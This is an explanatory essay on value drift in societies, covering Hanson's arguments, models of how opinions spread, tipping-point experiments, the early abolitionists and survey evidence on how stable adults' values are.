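# Why individuals have little incentive to care about value drift in their society

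## Value drift in a society, and the argument that no one has a reason to attend to it

A society's values are what its members hold to be good, right or worth pursuing, such as the belief that children should obey their parents or that people should marry for love. Norms are the rules that members expect one another to follow and enforce with praise, gossip or punishment. Values and norms usually go together, though a town may keep its shops shut on Sundays long after most of its people have stopped thinking the day holy. *Our Slapdash Cultural Change*, by the economist Robin Hanson, uses "culture" to mean values, norms and the virtues that people admire.

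Value drift is change over time in a society's values that nobody chose as a whole. People choose parts of it, as when somebody writes a pamphlet, a parliament passes a law, or parents decide what to teach at home. But no person or body decides the combined result, which later generations inherit. A society's trajectory is the course its values take over decades and generations. The term "drift" does not imply that the change is bad.

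"Value drift" can also mean change within a single mind. Dakara, in an entry on the forum LessWrong, applies the phrase to a person or an AI system whose goals shift over time, often in ways nobody intended. The two kinds of change can occur separately. Suppose that half the adults in a country are over fifty, and that 80 per cent of them think divorce is wrong, compared with 40 per cent of the younger half. The national figure is 60 per cent. Thirty years later the older half has died, the younger half has grown old, and only 20 per cent of the new young adults object to divorce. The national figure is now 30 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. A society's values can also stay the same while each person's change. If everyone becomes stricter at forty and the mix of ages is steady, the society as a whole becomes no stricter.

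### How the values of a society change

Values drift most visibly when living people are persuaded to change their views. In Hanson's account, many people notice a problem with an existing norm, but only a handful propose an alternative that spreads, usually through a youth movement. Those few have perhaps spent a few hundred hours on the question, and they succeed because they are persuasive, which he thinks has little to do with whether they are right. One reader objected that audiences are less passive than this and adopt only ideas that make sense to them.

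Generational replacement, as in the divorce example, can change a society's values without any adult changing their mind. Migration changes the mix of values in a country as people arrive and leave, even if each person's values stay the same. Differences in fertility work more slowly but can compound into a very large effect. A group that doubles every twenty years, as Hanson says the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Haredim do, would grow to about 33,000 times its original size in three centuries. That assumes that the children stay and keep their parents' values, which is a lot to assume over such a long period.

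Hanson (2018), in *On Value Drift*, gives a more abstract list of seven influences. Values tied to entrenched systems change less (inertia). Values that help their holders win contests become more common. Power passes at random from some people to others, individuals change internally, and whole populations change together. The remaining two, economic growth and the general context of technology and wealth, affect how much these changes matter and how fast they happen. When power passes from one faction to another, different values govern what happens, though the members of the society may believe just what they believed before. Hanson counts this as drift, but on the definition above it becomes drift only once it changes what people hold to be good.

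Surveys can miss some changes in a society's values. In *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, Nickel revives a scheme for classifying such changes that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed more than fifty years ago. A society may adopt or abandon a value, change which of its members hold it, or rank it higher or lower against other values. It may also extend the value to new things, as when people who already condemn cruelty begin to call the treatment of farm animals cruel. And it may change the standard for meeting the value, so that housing that once counted as decent no longer does. A pollster who asks every ten years whether people value decency might get the same answer each time, even while the last two kinds of change are happening.

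### Random walks, trends and progress

Hanson's 2018 post describes the historical trend in values as resembling a random walk. In a random walk, as the Duke University page *Simple forecasting models* explains, a quantity takes an independent random step in each period. Applying this to values requires some notion of distance. *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)* treats each possible system of values as a point in an abstract space, with similar systems close together. The typical distance from the starting point then grows without limit, in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. It is about ten step-lengths after 100 steps and about a hundred after 10,000. Values that drift this way may also never return to where they started. A random walk on a line or a flat grid returns sooner or later, but on a three-dimensional grid the chance that it ever does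 is only about one in three, and values surely vary along more than three dimensions.

In a directed change, the steps lean one way on average. Statisticians, confusingly, call that lean "drift". Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, gives the obvious estimate of it, which is the last value in a series minus the first, divided by the number of steps between them. The values in between cancel out, so a single stretch of history is rather weak evidence of whether a society's values were moving in a consistent direction or wandering. Hanson's remark is best read as an impression, since his post contains no measured series.

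Biologists use "drift" in yet another sense, to mean change without selection, and this has led to a dispute. Hanson had offered falling birth rates as the clearest case of cultural drift. *The demographic transition revisited* (2024), a post on a blog about cultural evolution, replies that the fall is not drift. Raising children takes resources that people could otherwise spend on learning and passing on ideas, so ideas that lower fertility may spread because they lower it. That would be selection acting on ideas rather than on families. The objection is fair if "drift" has its biological meaning, but it does not apply to value drift as defined here, because a change driven by selection is still one that nobody chose.

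Moral progress differs from both drift and a steady trend because it means change towards values that are better by some standard other than the fact that people now hold them. Drift may bring progress, and a steady trend may lead to terrible values. People tend to judge the past by the values they ended up with, so almost any change will look like progress to them. Hanson similarly says in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235* that changes in values typically end a fight between factions, and the winners then explain why everyone should be pleased with the result.

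### Hanson's diagnosis

Hanson has stated this worry twice, in different forms. He wrote the 2018 post in a dispute with people who feared AI with alien values, and argued that human values would drift regardless. If values follow a random walk, he reasons, there is "no obvious limit" to how far they can go. Anyone who cares about the distant future, and whose regard for other people's values falls quickly as those values diverge from their own, should therefore expect that future to go badly wrong. By Hanson's account, someone who discounts the future steeply or does not much mind unfamiliar values has little reason to worry. He also expects drift to speed up, because it tends to keep pace with social change, and expects people to see more of it because they will live longer. He ends by calling value drift a possibly lamentable fact of life that, for now, we cannot change.

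The later version is about whether a culture is adaptive rather than how far our descendants' values are from ours. A culture is adaptive, roughly, if its habits help its members survive and leave successors. Hanson (2025), in *Our Big Oops*, argues that cultures stay adaptive only when there are many of them, when the bad ones fail, and when neither their surroundings nor their own norms change too fast. He thinks all of this held three hundred years ago. There were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, population took about a thousand years to double, and war, famine and disease soon destroyed communities whose customs had become maladaptive. Since then those cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then, among elites, into something close to one. Cultures now rarely die, because of wealth and peace. The world economy doubles in under twenty years,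 and the people we most admire are often those who campaigned to change our norms.

Hanson is concerned with norms that are hard to depart from alone. He exempts things that individuals or firms can easily change by themselves, such as technology and business practice, where he sees record rates of innovation. He also no longer describes the drift as purely random. He suggests that part of it is a predictable return towards the habits of foragers, with more leisure and travel and less religion, work and childbearing, now that the pressures that made people into farmers have gone.

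He projects from this that population will peak and then decline, innovation will end, and small, fertile religious groups will eventually take over. This forecast is less well supported than the diagnosis. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with Hanson, calls the claim about innovation the weakest part of the case. It points out that Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson relies on, says his results are not a forecast. It also cites Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, who expect universities and other specialised institutions to make innovation depend less on population than it did in a village. Hanson replies that Boyd does not know the relevant economics.

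The main doubt about the later account is more basic, and concerns why it is bad for a culture not to be adaptive. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a post on LessWrong, observes that if the Amish replace modern liberal society, then selection among cultures is working just as it should. The losses Hanson mentions, of liberality and of our civilisation's creations, are losses only to somebody who already values them, so it is unclear why the argument needs evolution at all. Hanson agreed in the comments that he is concerned with things we value about our culture that a very different successor would discard, much as Romans who liked Roman culture had reason to resist its replacement by a Christian one. He added that the fall of such a global culture would probably do widespread damage. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* raises the same doubt and suspects the argument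 is circular, because we want to protect parts of our culture from natural selection, and on Hanson's theory this wish is part of what is destroying it.

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson gives another answer, which is that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to exist. This answer works only for people who have such aims. It seems fair to conclude that the theory of cultural evolution can at most explain why a culture is in danger, and that the reason to care has to come from what people already value.

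### The argument

Hanson writes for readers who care what happens in a few centuries. The argument that individuals have no incentive to care about value drift is about self-interested people, meaning those who consider only effects on their own welfare when they choose. A person has an incentive to do something if she can expect doing it to improve her own welfare. A moral reason counts in favour of doing it whether or not she gains.

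"Caring" is also ambiguous. A woman may care about the decline of religion in her country in the sense that she regrets it, an attitude that may require no sacrifice. She may seek information by reading about how and why it is happening. Or she may act at some sacrifice to herself, by giving money, campaigning, or sending her children to a distant school. The argument is about seeking information and acting.

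1. One person's effect on the trajectory of her society's values is negligible, meaning too small to matter to her own welfare, though not necessarily zero.
2. A self-interested person counts only effects on her own welfare.
3. The drift reaches her whatever she does.
4. Learning about the drift costs time and attention, and resisting it costs effort, money or the goodwill of her neighbours.
5. So a self-interested person has no incentive to learn about value drift or to resist it.

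Suppose, for illustration, that a better trajectory for society would be worth £100,000 to a citizen over her lifetime, and that a year of campaigning would raise the chance of it by one in ten million. Her expected gain from campaigning is then one penny. The argument does not require her stake, the £100,000, to be small. She may lose a great deal from the way her society is going, but campaigning would barely change the chance of that loss, so the loss gives her little reason to campaign.

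The argument depends on its third step as well as its first, because people can have an incentive to learn about something they cannot change. Nobody can change the weather, but people check the forecast because they can take an umbrella. Similarly, a person who could protect herself from value drift would have an incentive to learn about it even if she had no influence over it. The argument therefore has to assume both that she cannot influence the drift and that she cannot protect herself from it.

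In economics, an externality is an effect of a choice on people other than the chooser. If her campaign does a little good, nearly all of that good is an externality, since it goes to millions of strangers and to people not yet born. A public good benefits all the members of a group, including those who did not help to supply it. A better trajectory is a public good for those who would gain from it.

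Econlib's *Prices and the Possibility of Civilization* makes a similar argument about elections. Because a single vote is extremely unlikely to decide the result, it argues, voters have very weak incentives to form well-founded beliefs about the common good. Hanson makes a similar point about culture on The Jim Rutt Show. He says that a firm's managers can make a lot of money by keeping its culture healthy and can fire almost anyone, yet they usually fail to repair a decaying culture. The leaders of whole societies, he says, have much weaker incentives and powers.

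The argument applies to any self-interested person whose influence is negligible, because its five steps depend on nothing else about her. That could be nearly everyone at once, and the argument would apply even if they would all be better off had their values changed differently. It doesn't establish what any of them ought to do, since someone could accept every step and still believe she has a moral reason to resist the drift, for the sake of the people who will live with the result.

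## How far one person can move a society's values

The argument starts from the claim that one person's effect on how her society's values change is negligible, which can mean three things. Her effect may be certain but a tiny share of the outcome, as when a spoonful of water raises the level of a reservoir. She may have a tiny chance of being pivotal, meaning that the outcome would have been different without her, and otherwise have no effect. Or her effect may be imperceptible.

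Suppose a citizen in a society of 100 million people would gain £100,000 if its values took a better course. If she is certain to move those values one hundred-millionth of the way, and the benefits grow in proportion, she gains a tenth of a penny. If she has one chance in 100 million of moving them the whole way, her expected gain is also a tenth of a penny, though she will almost certainly gain nothing. The two cases differ in value when the benefits do not grow in proportion. For example, a slight softening of opinion about divorce may help nobody until opinion has softened enough to change the law. Her tiny contribution is then worth nothing to her unless it happens to bring opinion to that point.

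A person's effect on her society's values can be large and still be impossible to trace. A woman's remark at a dinner might start a change that spreads through her whole country without her or anyone else ever knowing. So the lack of a visible effect doesn't show that a person's efforts achieved little. Estimating what they are likely to achieve requires some account of how opinions pass from one person to another.

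### When people average what they hear

One such account is a model largely due to the statistician Morris DeGroot. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, the economists Golub and Jackson (2007) use it to work out how much influence each member of a group has. Each person starts with an opinion that a number can express, such as how important it is, from 0 to 100, that shops close on Sundays. She divides her attention among other people, and perhaps herself, in fixed shares that add up to one. In every round, each person replaces her opinion with the average of the opinions she listens to, weighted by those shares.

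Golub and Jackson give an example with three people, here called Ann, Beth and Carol. Ann splits her attention equally between Beth and Carol. Beth listens only to Ann, and Carol only to Beth. If Ann starts at 100 and the others at 0, their opinions change as follows.

| Round | Ann | Beth | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
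| 4 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 | 37.5 | 50 | 25 |
| Eventually | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The group settles on 40 because Ann's influence weight is 2/5. A person's influence weight is the share of the group's eventual opinion that comes from that person's starting opinion. Beth's is also 2/5 and Carol's is 1/5, so if Carol alone had started at 100, the group would have settled on 20.

These weights measure each person's influence, which is the sum of her listeners' influences, each multiplied by the share of attention that listener gives her. If T<sub>ij</sub> is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j, then j's influence is s<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>T<sub>ij</sub>, and all the influences add up to one. Carol has half of Ann's attention and nobody else's, so her influence is half of Ann's 2/5, or 1/5. Ann's only listener is Beth, who has an influence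 of 2/5 and gives Ann all her attention, so Ann's influence is also 2/5.

A group will reach a shared opinion if everyone listens to everyone else, directly or through others, and opinions do not get caught in a cycle. A group can also agree without all these links, since people who all listen only to one person end up with her opinion. But cycles prevent agreement, as when two people each adopt the other's view and keep swapping views forever. If Carol listened to Ann instead of Beth, the three of them could also keep oscillating.

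Now suppose that 100 million people all listen equally to everyone, themselves included. They agree after one round, and each has an influence weight of one in 100 million. A citizen who changed her starting opinion from 0 to 100 would move the shared opinion by a millionth of a point. Her influence is "negligible" in the first sense, because it is certain but tiny.

Real people listen to only a few others, which makes some people more influential than the rest. If attention is mutual and everyone divides it equally among their contacts, a person's share of influence is their number of contacts divided by the sum of everyone's. In a country of 100 million people who average 100 contacts each, someone with 1,000 contacts has one ten-millionth of the total influence, which is ten times the average person's share but still almost none.

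Golub and Jackson found that a large group of people with patchy information ends up close to the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Otherwise, one person's mistakes continue to affect the group's conclusion, however large the group becomes. There may be no such truth about values, but the result about influence doesn't depend on one. They point out that the same mathematics covers behaviour that people adjust to match their neighbours or to escape social pressure.

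The largest influence weight does not shrink as a society grows if a small group gets some fixed share of everyone's attention, directly or through others. Suppose each follower gives a tenth of her attention to one leader, the leader gives a tenth of hers to all the followers together, and everyone relies on her own opinion for the rest. The leader's weight is then one half, whether there are a hundred followers or 100 million, while each follower in the larger society has a weight of about one in 200 million. The leader's weight depends on how much attention she gets compared with how much she gives, so she would still have at least half if followers gave her only a thousandth of their attention and she gave them no more than that in return.

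Influence can be just as lopsided when nobody is a celebrity. Golub and Jackson describe a line of people in which each listens mostly to the person in front and slightly to the person behind. If those shares are nine-tenths and one-tenth, and the woman at the front gives nine-tenths to herself, she has about 89 per cent of the influence over the whole line, though only one other person listens to her directly. The first premise therefore holds for nearly everybody in a large society, but it may be quite false for a few people, who need not have the biggest audiences.

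DeGroot's model also assumes that everyone starts with an opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) drops that assumption and finds that the eventual outcome may reflect only a fraction of the initial opinions. Each of those opinions is weighted roughly by how much of the network lies closest to the person who holds it. If only 1,000 people out of 100 million have a view on some new moral question, their weights average one in 1,000. This is a real exception to the premise, and it probably matters most for new technologies and practices, which most people have never had to form an opinion about. It matters much less for someone who hopes to change what her country thinks about marriage or religion.

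Both versions of the model assume that each person's attention to others never changes, and both end in agreement, which large societies seldom reach. Golub and Jackson note that agreement comes slowly when a society consists of groups whose members listen mostly to each other. A person's opinion may then affect her own group for decades before it has much effect elsewhere.

### When people copy one another

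Someone who has heard both that divorce is a sin and that it is nobody else's business may adopt one view instead of averaging the two. The voter model describes people who do this. Each person holds one of two values, and from time to time someone picks another person at random and adopts that person's value.

Suppose that one person among N starts with a new value. At every step, the number of people who hold it is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, so the expected number stays at one. The process can end only when everyone or no one holds the value, so the value must take over with probability 1/N to keep the expected number at one. Otherwise it dies out, usually soon.

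With 100 million people, the innovator has one chance in 100 million of converting everyone. Her expected effect is the same as in the averaging model, where she was certain to move opinion by one part in 100 million. But now she will almost certainly have no lasting effect, which makes her influence "negligible" in the second sense. Even if she did convert everyone, it would happen far too late to benefit her. A takeover needs about N rounds, each long enough for every person to copy once on average. If people reconsidered their values every day, that would take about 270,000 years.

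Well-connected people may speed up agreement. Sood, Antal and Redner (2008), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, found that groups reach agreement quickly when some members have far more links than others. In such a network, the chance that one person's value spreads to everyone equals her share of all the links, which is also her influence weight when contacts average one another's opinions. In the extreme case where everybody is linked only to one central person, a value that she alone holds at first spreads to everyone half the time.

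But being well connected helps only if people copy their contacts' values. If people instead press their values on a randomly chosen contact, being well connected is a handicap, because so many people are pressing their values on the well-connected person. With 1,000 people around her, the chance that the central person's value takes over falls from one half to about one in a million. Sood and colleagues report the same reversal for a new value that has some advantage over the old one. Its chance of taking over is proportional to its first holder's number of links when people copy, and inversely proportional to that number when people press their values on others. So it is hard to tell who is influential from a map of who knows whom.

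An advantage in appeal makes a much bigger difference than connections do. If a new value is slightly more appealing, so that its holders are 1 per cent likelier to gain a convert than to lose one, its chance of taking over a large, well-mixed population is about 1 per cent. This chance hardly depends on how large the population is, because nearly all the risk of dying out comes early, while only a few people hold the value. Someone who thought of an attractive moral idea would therefore seem to have quite good prospects of changing her society, which is a serious problem for the first premise.

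This exception matters less if other people are likely to have the same idea. Suppose 500 people have it independently, each with a 1 per cent chance of starting something that lasts. At least one of them will almost certainly succeed, and removing any one of them lowers that chance by about one in 15,000. An idea that appeals to many people when they hear it will often have occurred to several of them already, so the people with the best chance of starting a change may also be the easiest to replace. The exception is strongest for ideas that are attractive but very unlikely to occur to anyone else.

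Economists make a similar assumption about copying across generations. Nunn (2022), in *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior*, describes a society in which followers of tradition copy a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, while others give up some of their payoff to find out for themselves what works. He says the random choice should not be taken literally. When circumstances change, the people who investigate switch at once and the traditional ones follow over several generations, so the circumstances determine the direction of change. Nunn's society has a continuum of members, infinitely many of them, so the model assumes that no single person has any weight and can't be counted as evidence that individuals have no influence.

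### When people wait for others

People often wait to see how many others have acted before they act themselves, and one person can then make an enormous difference. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before she will. At that point, the benefits she sees in joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks she sees.

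Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1 and will join once one other person is rioting, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

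The same might happen with shopkeepers in a town where shops close on Sundays. Each may be willing to open once enough others have, and the custom may survive for years because one shopkeeper is slightly more timid than her predecessor. She is pivotal, so the first premise is false in her case.

Granovetter's other examples suggest that this sensitivity also occurs when thresholds are not evenly spaced. In one, the thresholds in a crowd of 100 follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If their standard deviation is below about 12.2, at most about six people riot. Just above that, nearly all 100 do. In another example, crowds of 100 form at random in a city where each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common. In 37 per cent of these crowds nobody is willing to start, and in another 14 per cent one person starts but nobody joins. About half of all crowds therefore produce one rioter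 or none, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly.

These results depend on people acting exactly when the number taking part reaches their threshold. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people occasionally join too early or hold back too long by mistake. They drew groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical spread. Without errors, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the others stalled. With an average error rate of 3 per cent, every group reached full participation within about 25 steps, because someone eventually filled the gap by joining too early. Groups of 1,000 took about ten steps, while groups of ten stayed very unpredictable.

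Macy and Evtushenko also found that errors can make the outcome less predictable when a group has too few instigators, because an accidental one may or may not appear. That accidental instigator might well be pivotal, but she couldn't have planned on it. Their results, like Granovetter's, come from simulations, so they don't show how often real people are pivotal. They suggest, though, that the timid shopkeeper matters a great deal in a village and much less in a country, where some eccentric will open anyway.

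A self-interested person also needs to know beforehand that she is pivotal, which is difficult because other people's thresholds are hard to observe and they may not know their own. Thresholds govern what people do, and that can change before their values change, or without their values changing. For example, a shopkeeper who opens on Sunday because everyone else has may still think it's wrong.

### How large a minority has to be

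Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested something like this on real people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random, and both partners saw a picture of the same face and typed a name for it. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not. Players saw only their own partner's answer and did not know how large the group was. Even so, every group soon settled on one name.

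Then a committed minority, who were confederates of the researchers but looked like ordinary players to everyone else, began using a new name. Centola and colleagues explain in their supplementary material that the confederates all switched to it at the same moment and kept using it until the game ended.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, they failed to establish the new name. A few ordinary players switched to it and then switched back, and by the last round an average of only 6 per cent were using it. In the five groups where confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, most of the ordinary players adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. One of the successful groups had only one more confederate than a group that failed.

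That confederate was pivotal only because several others were already committed. Centola and colleagues also simulated larger populations. The tipping point stayed at 24.2 per cent as the population grew from 1,000 to 100,000, so the number of committed people needed rose from 242 to 24,200. If the same share applied in a country of 100 million, a change would need about 24 million committed people. One more person would make the difference only if the number already committed was one short of the threshold, and she would have little reason to expect that.

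Centola and colleagues say that the 25 per cent threshold is not universal. It depends on how far back people remember, and reaches about 40 per cent in their simulations if people take account of their last 100 encounters. It also depends on preferences, and a minority of less than 10 per cent is enough if ordinary members like the new convention twice as much as the old one. Earlier researchers had proposed thresholds from 10 to 40 per cent. In a country of 100 million, even 10 per cent is 10 million people.

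Values are probably harder to change than names for a face, since no one in the experiment had grown up with the old name or thought the new one immoral. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment can create further resistance, though in their simulations a bias towards the established convention only slightly raised the share of people needed to overturn it. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a later, larger laboratory experiment that is closer to value drift in one respect. Preferences in its groups change gradually, so pressure to conform can keep an old norm in place after people have lost their reasons for liking it.

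The bigger limitation, for a self-interested person, is that the researchers supplied the committed minority. The confederates did not have to find one another, agree on a name, or bear the losses that an ordinary player would have suffered by repeatedly using the wrong one. A citizen who wants to change her society's values has to persuade people to join such a minority, and each of them has as little reason to join as she has.

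### Benjamin Lay and the early abolitionists

The obvious counterexample is the abolition of slavery, one of the largest moral changes in history, which began with very few people. Benjamin Lay, an English Quaker who had seen slavery up close in Barbados, moved to Philadelphia in the early 1730s, when many leading Quakers there owned slaves. In 1737 he published a book that denounced slave-keepers as apostates. The next year, at the Quakers' yearly meeting, he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of blood-red juice, which spattered the people around him. The Quakers disowned him. Yet in 1758, the year before he died, the same yearly meeting resolved to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 it forbade them to own any. Quakers also made up most of the committee that launched the British campaign against the slave trade in 1787.

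Historians disagree about how much of this was Lay's doing. Marcus Rediker's biography *The Fearless Benjamin Lay* (2017) credits him with a large part in turning the Quakers against slavery. Others give more of the credit to John Woolman and Anthony Benezet, who worked patiently within the society that had expelled Lay. Jean Soderlund's *Quakers and Slavery* (1985) traces a decline in slaveholding among the meeting's leaders before the meeting acted, which suggests that reformers faced fewer opponents with something to lose. Lay was also not the first to object. Four men in Germantown, near Philadelphia, had signed a protest against slavery in 1688, and Ralph Sandiford had published a book against it in 1729. Because several people might have started the change, it depended less on any one of them.

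Historians also disagree about whether campaigners mattered at all. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as the plantation economy of the West Indies declined. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that this economy was still thriving when Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807. If Drescher is right, it is more plausible that moral campaigning made the difference, but that doesn't show that any one campaigner did. Christopher Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that organised abolitionism in Britain was far from inevitable and owed a good deal to the crisis of the American Revolution. On that view, history could easily have gone differently, but for reasons that no abolitionist controlled.

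Lay probably had far more influence than the average subject of the British Empire. He was addressing a small religious society whose members paid close attention to one another, and that society later influenced abolition far more than its size would suggest. One person can have substantial influence in a small group, and occasionally the group turns out to matter, though Lay could hardly have known in 1738 that his would.

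We also know about Lay because his side won. Suppose that 10,000 people in his century devoted their lives to some unpopular moral cause, and that each had one chance in 1,000 of making a lasting difference. About ten would succeed, and if biographers wrote only about those ten, their readers would never come across a failure. The true odds are unknown because nobody has counted the people who failed. Many of them left no record. Others campaigned for values that we are glad did not spread, and we tend not to think of them as moral reformers. A fair estimate of a campaigner's prospects would have to include everyone who tried and use only what they could have known at the time.

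Even fairly good odds would give a self-interested person little reason to try. A 1 in 1,000 chance of success is 100,000 times better than an equal share of influence among 100 million people, but with £100,000 at stake it is worth only £100. Leaving aside any fame or satisfaction from campaigning, £100 does not make up for twenty years of work and the loss of most of one's friends. Lay was a free man who owned no slaves, so abolition would have brought him little material benefit even if he had been certain of achieving it.

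## When drift harms the person who lives through it

Direct harm from value drift may not be enough to make a self-interested person pay attention to it. The harm gives her a stake, which is how much she gains or loses from the course her society's values take, whoever causes it, but it gives her no influence over that course.

Suppose a woman will lose £100,000 over her lifetime if her neighbours come to despise her religion. If a year of campaigning has the earlier one-in-ten-million chance of preventing this, it is worth a penny to her. She would have to stand to lose £100 billion for it to be worth £10,000.

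She can, however, protect herself without changing anyone's mind. She might keep quiet about her religion, live among people who share it, or move abroad. If moving costs her £30,000 and spares her four-fifths of the £100,000 loss, she gains £50,000 by going.

She also has an incentive to find out whether her neighbours will turn against her. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that they will. If she has to decide now, her best choice is to move. Her expected cost is then £40,000, which is £30,000 for moving plus an even chance of losing £20,000 that moving can't save. If she could find out first, she would move only if they were going to turn against her, and her expected cost would fall to £25,000. The information is therefore worth £15,000 to her, though she still has almost no reason to resist the drift.

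Her escape may even help the drift continue. If the people a change harms most leave first, fewer of those who remain will object to it.

### Why the stake is often small

Much of the change in a society's values comes too late to affect people now alive. In the earlier example of generational replacement, the share of adults who think divorce is wrong fell from 60 to 30 per cent over thirty years. If it fell evenly, a woman who was 75 at the start and had ten years to live would see only a third of the change.

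A young woman would live through all of the drift, but the worst would come when she was old, and people usually give less weight to distant losses than to immediate ones. If she discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, a loss of £100,000 in forty years counts for about £31,000 today. At 5 per cent, it counts for about £14,000.

She may also change along with everyone else. If she comes to think divorce is acceptable, the society she dreaded at thirty may suit her well at sixty. But changing with society doesn't prevent every kind of loss. A member of an unpopular minority who comes to share the majority's low opinion of it can still lose her job, and she also despises herself.

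### Whether adults keep their values

Sociologists have tested how often adults change their values by asking the same people the same questions several times. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey interviewed three groups of people, each three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 items on opinions and on behaviour such as churchgoing.

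Suppose a man answers "yes" to a survey question in 2008 and "no" in 2010. If he has changed his mind for good, his 2010 answer better predicts what he will say in 2012. If he has a settled view and merely wavered, both answers predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated how much weight to give the second answer when predicting the third. A weight of 0.5 means that people return to a settled view, and a weight near 1 means that their changes last. Most of the weights fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 questions showed no sign of lasting change.

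One question was whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had been wavering, about half, or 129, would have kept the new answer at the third interview. 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, seem to have changed their minds permanently. This share was below 1 per cent for most items and never above 5 per cent.

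Gay rights was the clearest exception. Answers to all six questions about it showed lasting change during years when leading politicians were also changing their positions. Opinion on legalising marijuana shifted then too, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute this mainly to younger people replacing older ones. On some other questions, including whether most people can be trusted, lasting change occurred among people under thirty but not among older people.

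The weights in their method would not reflect a shift in which everyone moved the same distance in the same direction, yet this is the kind of shift that would change a person's values along with her society's. Four years is also a short time in which to observe people changing their minds.

Later work covers longer periods. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) concludes that adults change in lasting ways, but that these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, 2023) reports an average change of about 0.07 of a standard deviation in ten years, which is less than two points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

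Edelmann and colleagues analysed 609 items from seven surveys in Australia, Germany, Great Britain, Switzerland and the United States. They set aside temporary wavering and asked how much of the remaining variation in answers came from people changing during the survey rather than from lasting differences between people. The share was 9.4 per cent for the median item and 26 per cent for the highest. Unlike the earlier method, theirs counts steady movement shared by everyone as change. Religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties were among the subjects on which people changed least. The lasting differences may include changes that people made as adults before their first interview, so the results don't show that views are entirely fixed in childhood.

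Most adults, then, can't count on adopting the values of the young. A woman who dislikes how values are changing when she is thirty will probably still dislike it at sixty, when more of the people around her take the new values for granted. This gives her a larger stake in the drift than she would have if her own values changed too. But where values change mainly because younger generations replace older ones, they change slowly, and more of the change comes after she is dead. The stake is probably largest for people who have recently settled into their values and have most of their lives ahead of them.

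### Conventions and ends

Whether drift harms someone also depends on what her values do for her. In the LessWrong discussion *A funny argument for traditional morality*, the poster's brother, a devout Christian, is reported as arguing that the poster got many of his values from a society shaped by Christianity. Those values may drift, the brother argues, and most drift would be harmful by the poster's current standards. The poster should therefore keep pulling his values back towards their source, preferably one that doesn't change, such as a book. Several readers objected that Christian teaching has changed a good deal too. Another pointed out that once the poster's values had drifted, he would have no obvious reason to want the old ones back.

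One commenter thought that much drift is harmless. He argued that people value some things only because they are conventions, and that these can change safely if they change slowly enough for people to keep up. For example, teenagers' ideas about make-up, piercings and hair can drift harmlessly as long as everybody still knows what to aim for. He also suggested that almost all moral values are like this. He thought they come from egoism, which reciprocity and social convention make more effective, though he admitted that he was only trying the theory out.

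Another participant replied that people don't much mind when a means to an end changes, but that some values must be ends in themselves, because "it can't be instrumental values all the way down". People would expect those values to resist change. The first commenter agreed that such values exist but maintained that very few moral values are among them.

A change of manners fits the commenter's theory well. Suppose strangers in a country gradually stop addressing one another by title and surname and start using first names. An elderly man finds this jarring for a year or two and then gets used to it. Once everybody follows the new custom, it works as well as the old one, as is usual in what economists call a coordination game, where each person does best by doing what the others do. If the custom had changed overnight, he would have offended many of the people he met. But if he thinks the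 young owe respect to the old for its own sake, he has lost something he cared about, even though the change was gradual.

Suppose that a country gradually stops tolerating the man's religious minority. The theory does badly here, even if he is a complete egoist. Losing toleration harms him even if he values it only because it protects his job and property. A slow change is better for him than a sudden one because he has time to sell his house, but the result is still harmful. He can't keep up with the new convention as he did with first names, because he would have to give up his religion or pretend that he had.

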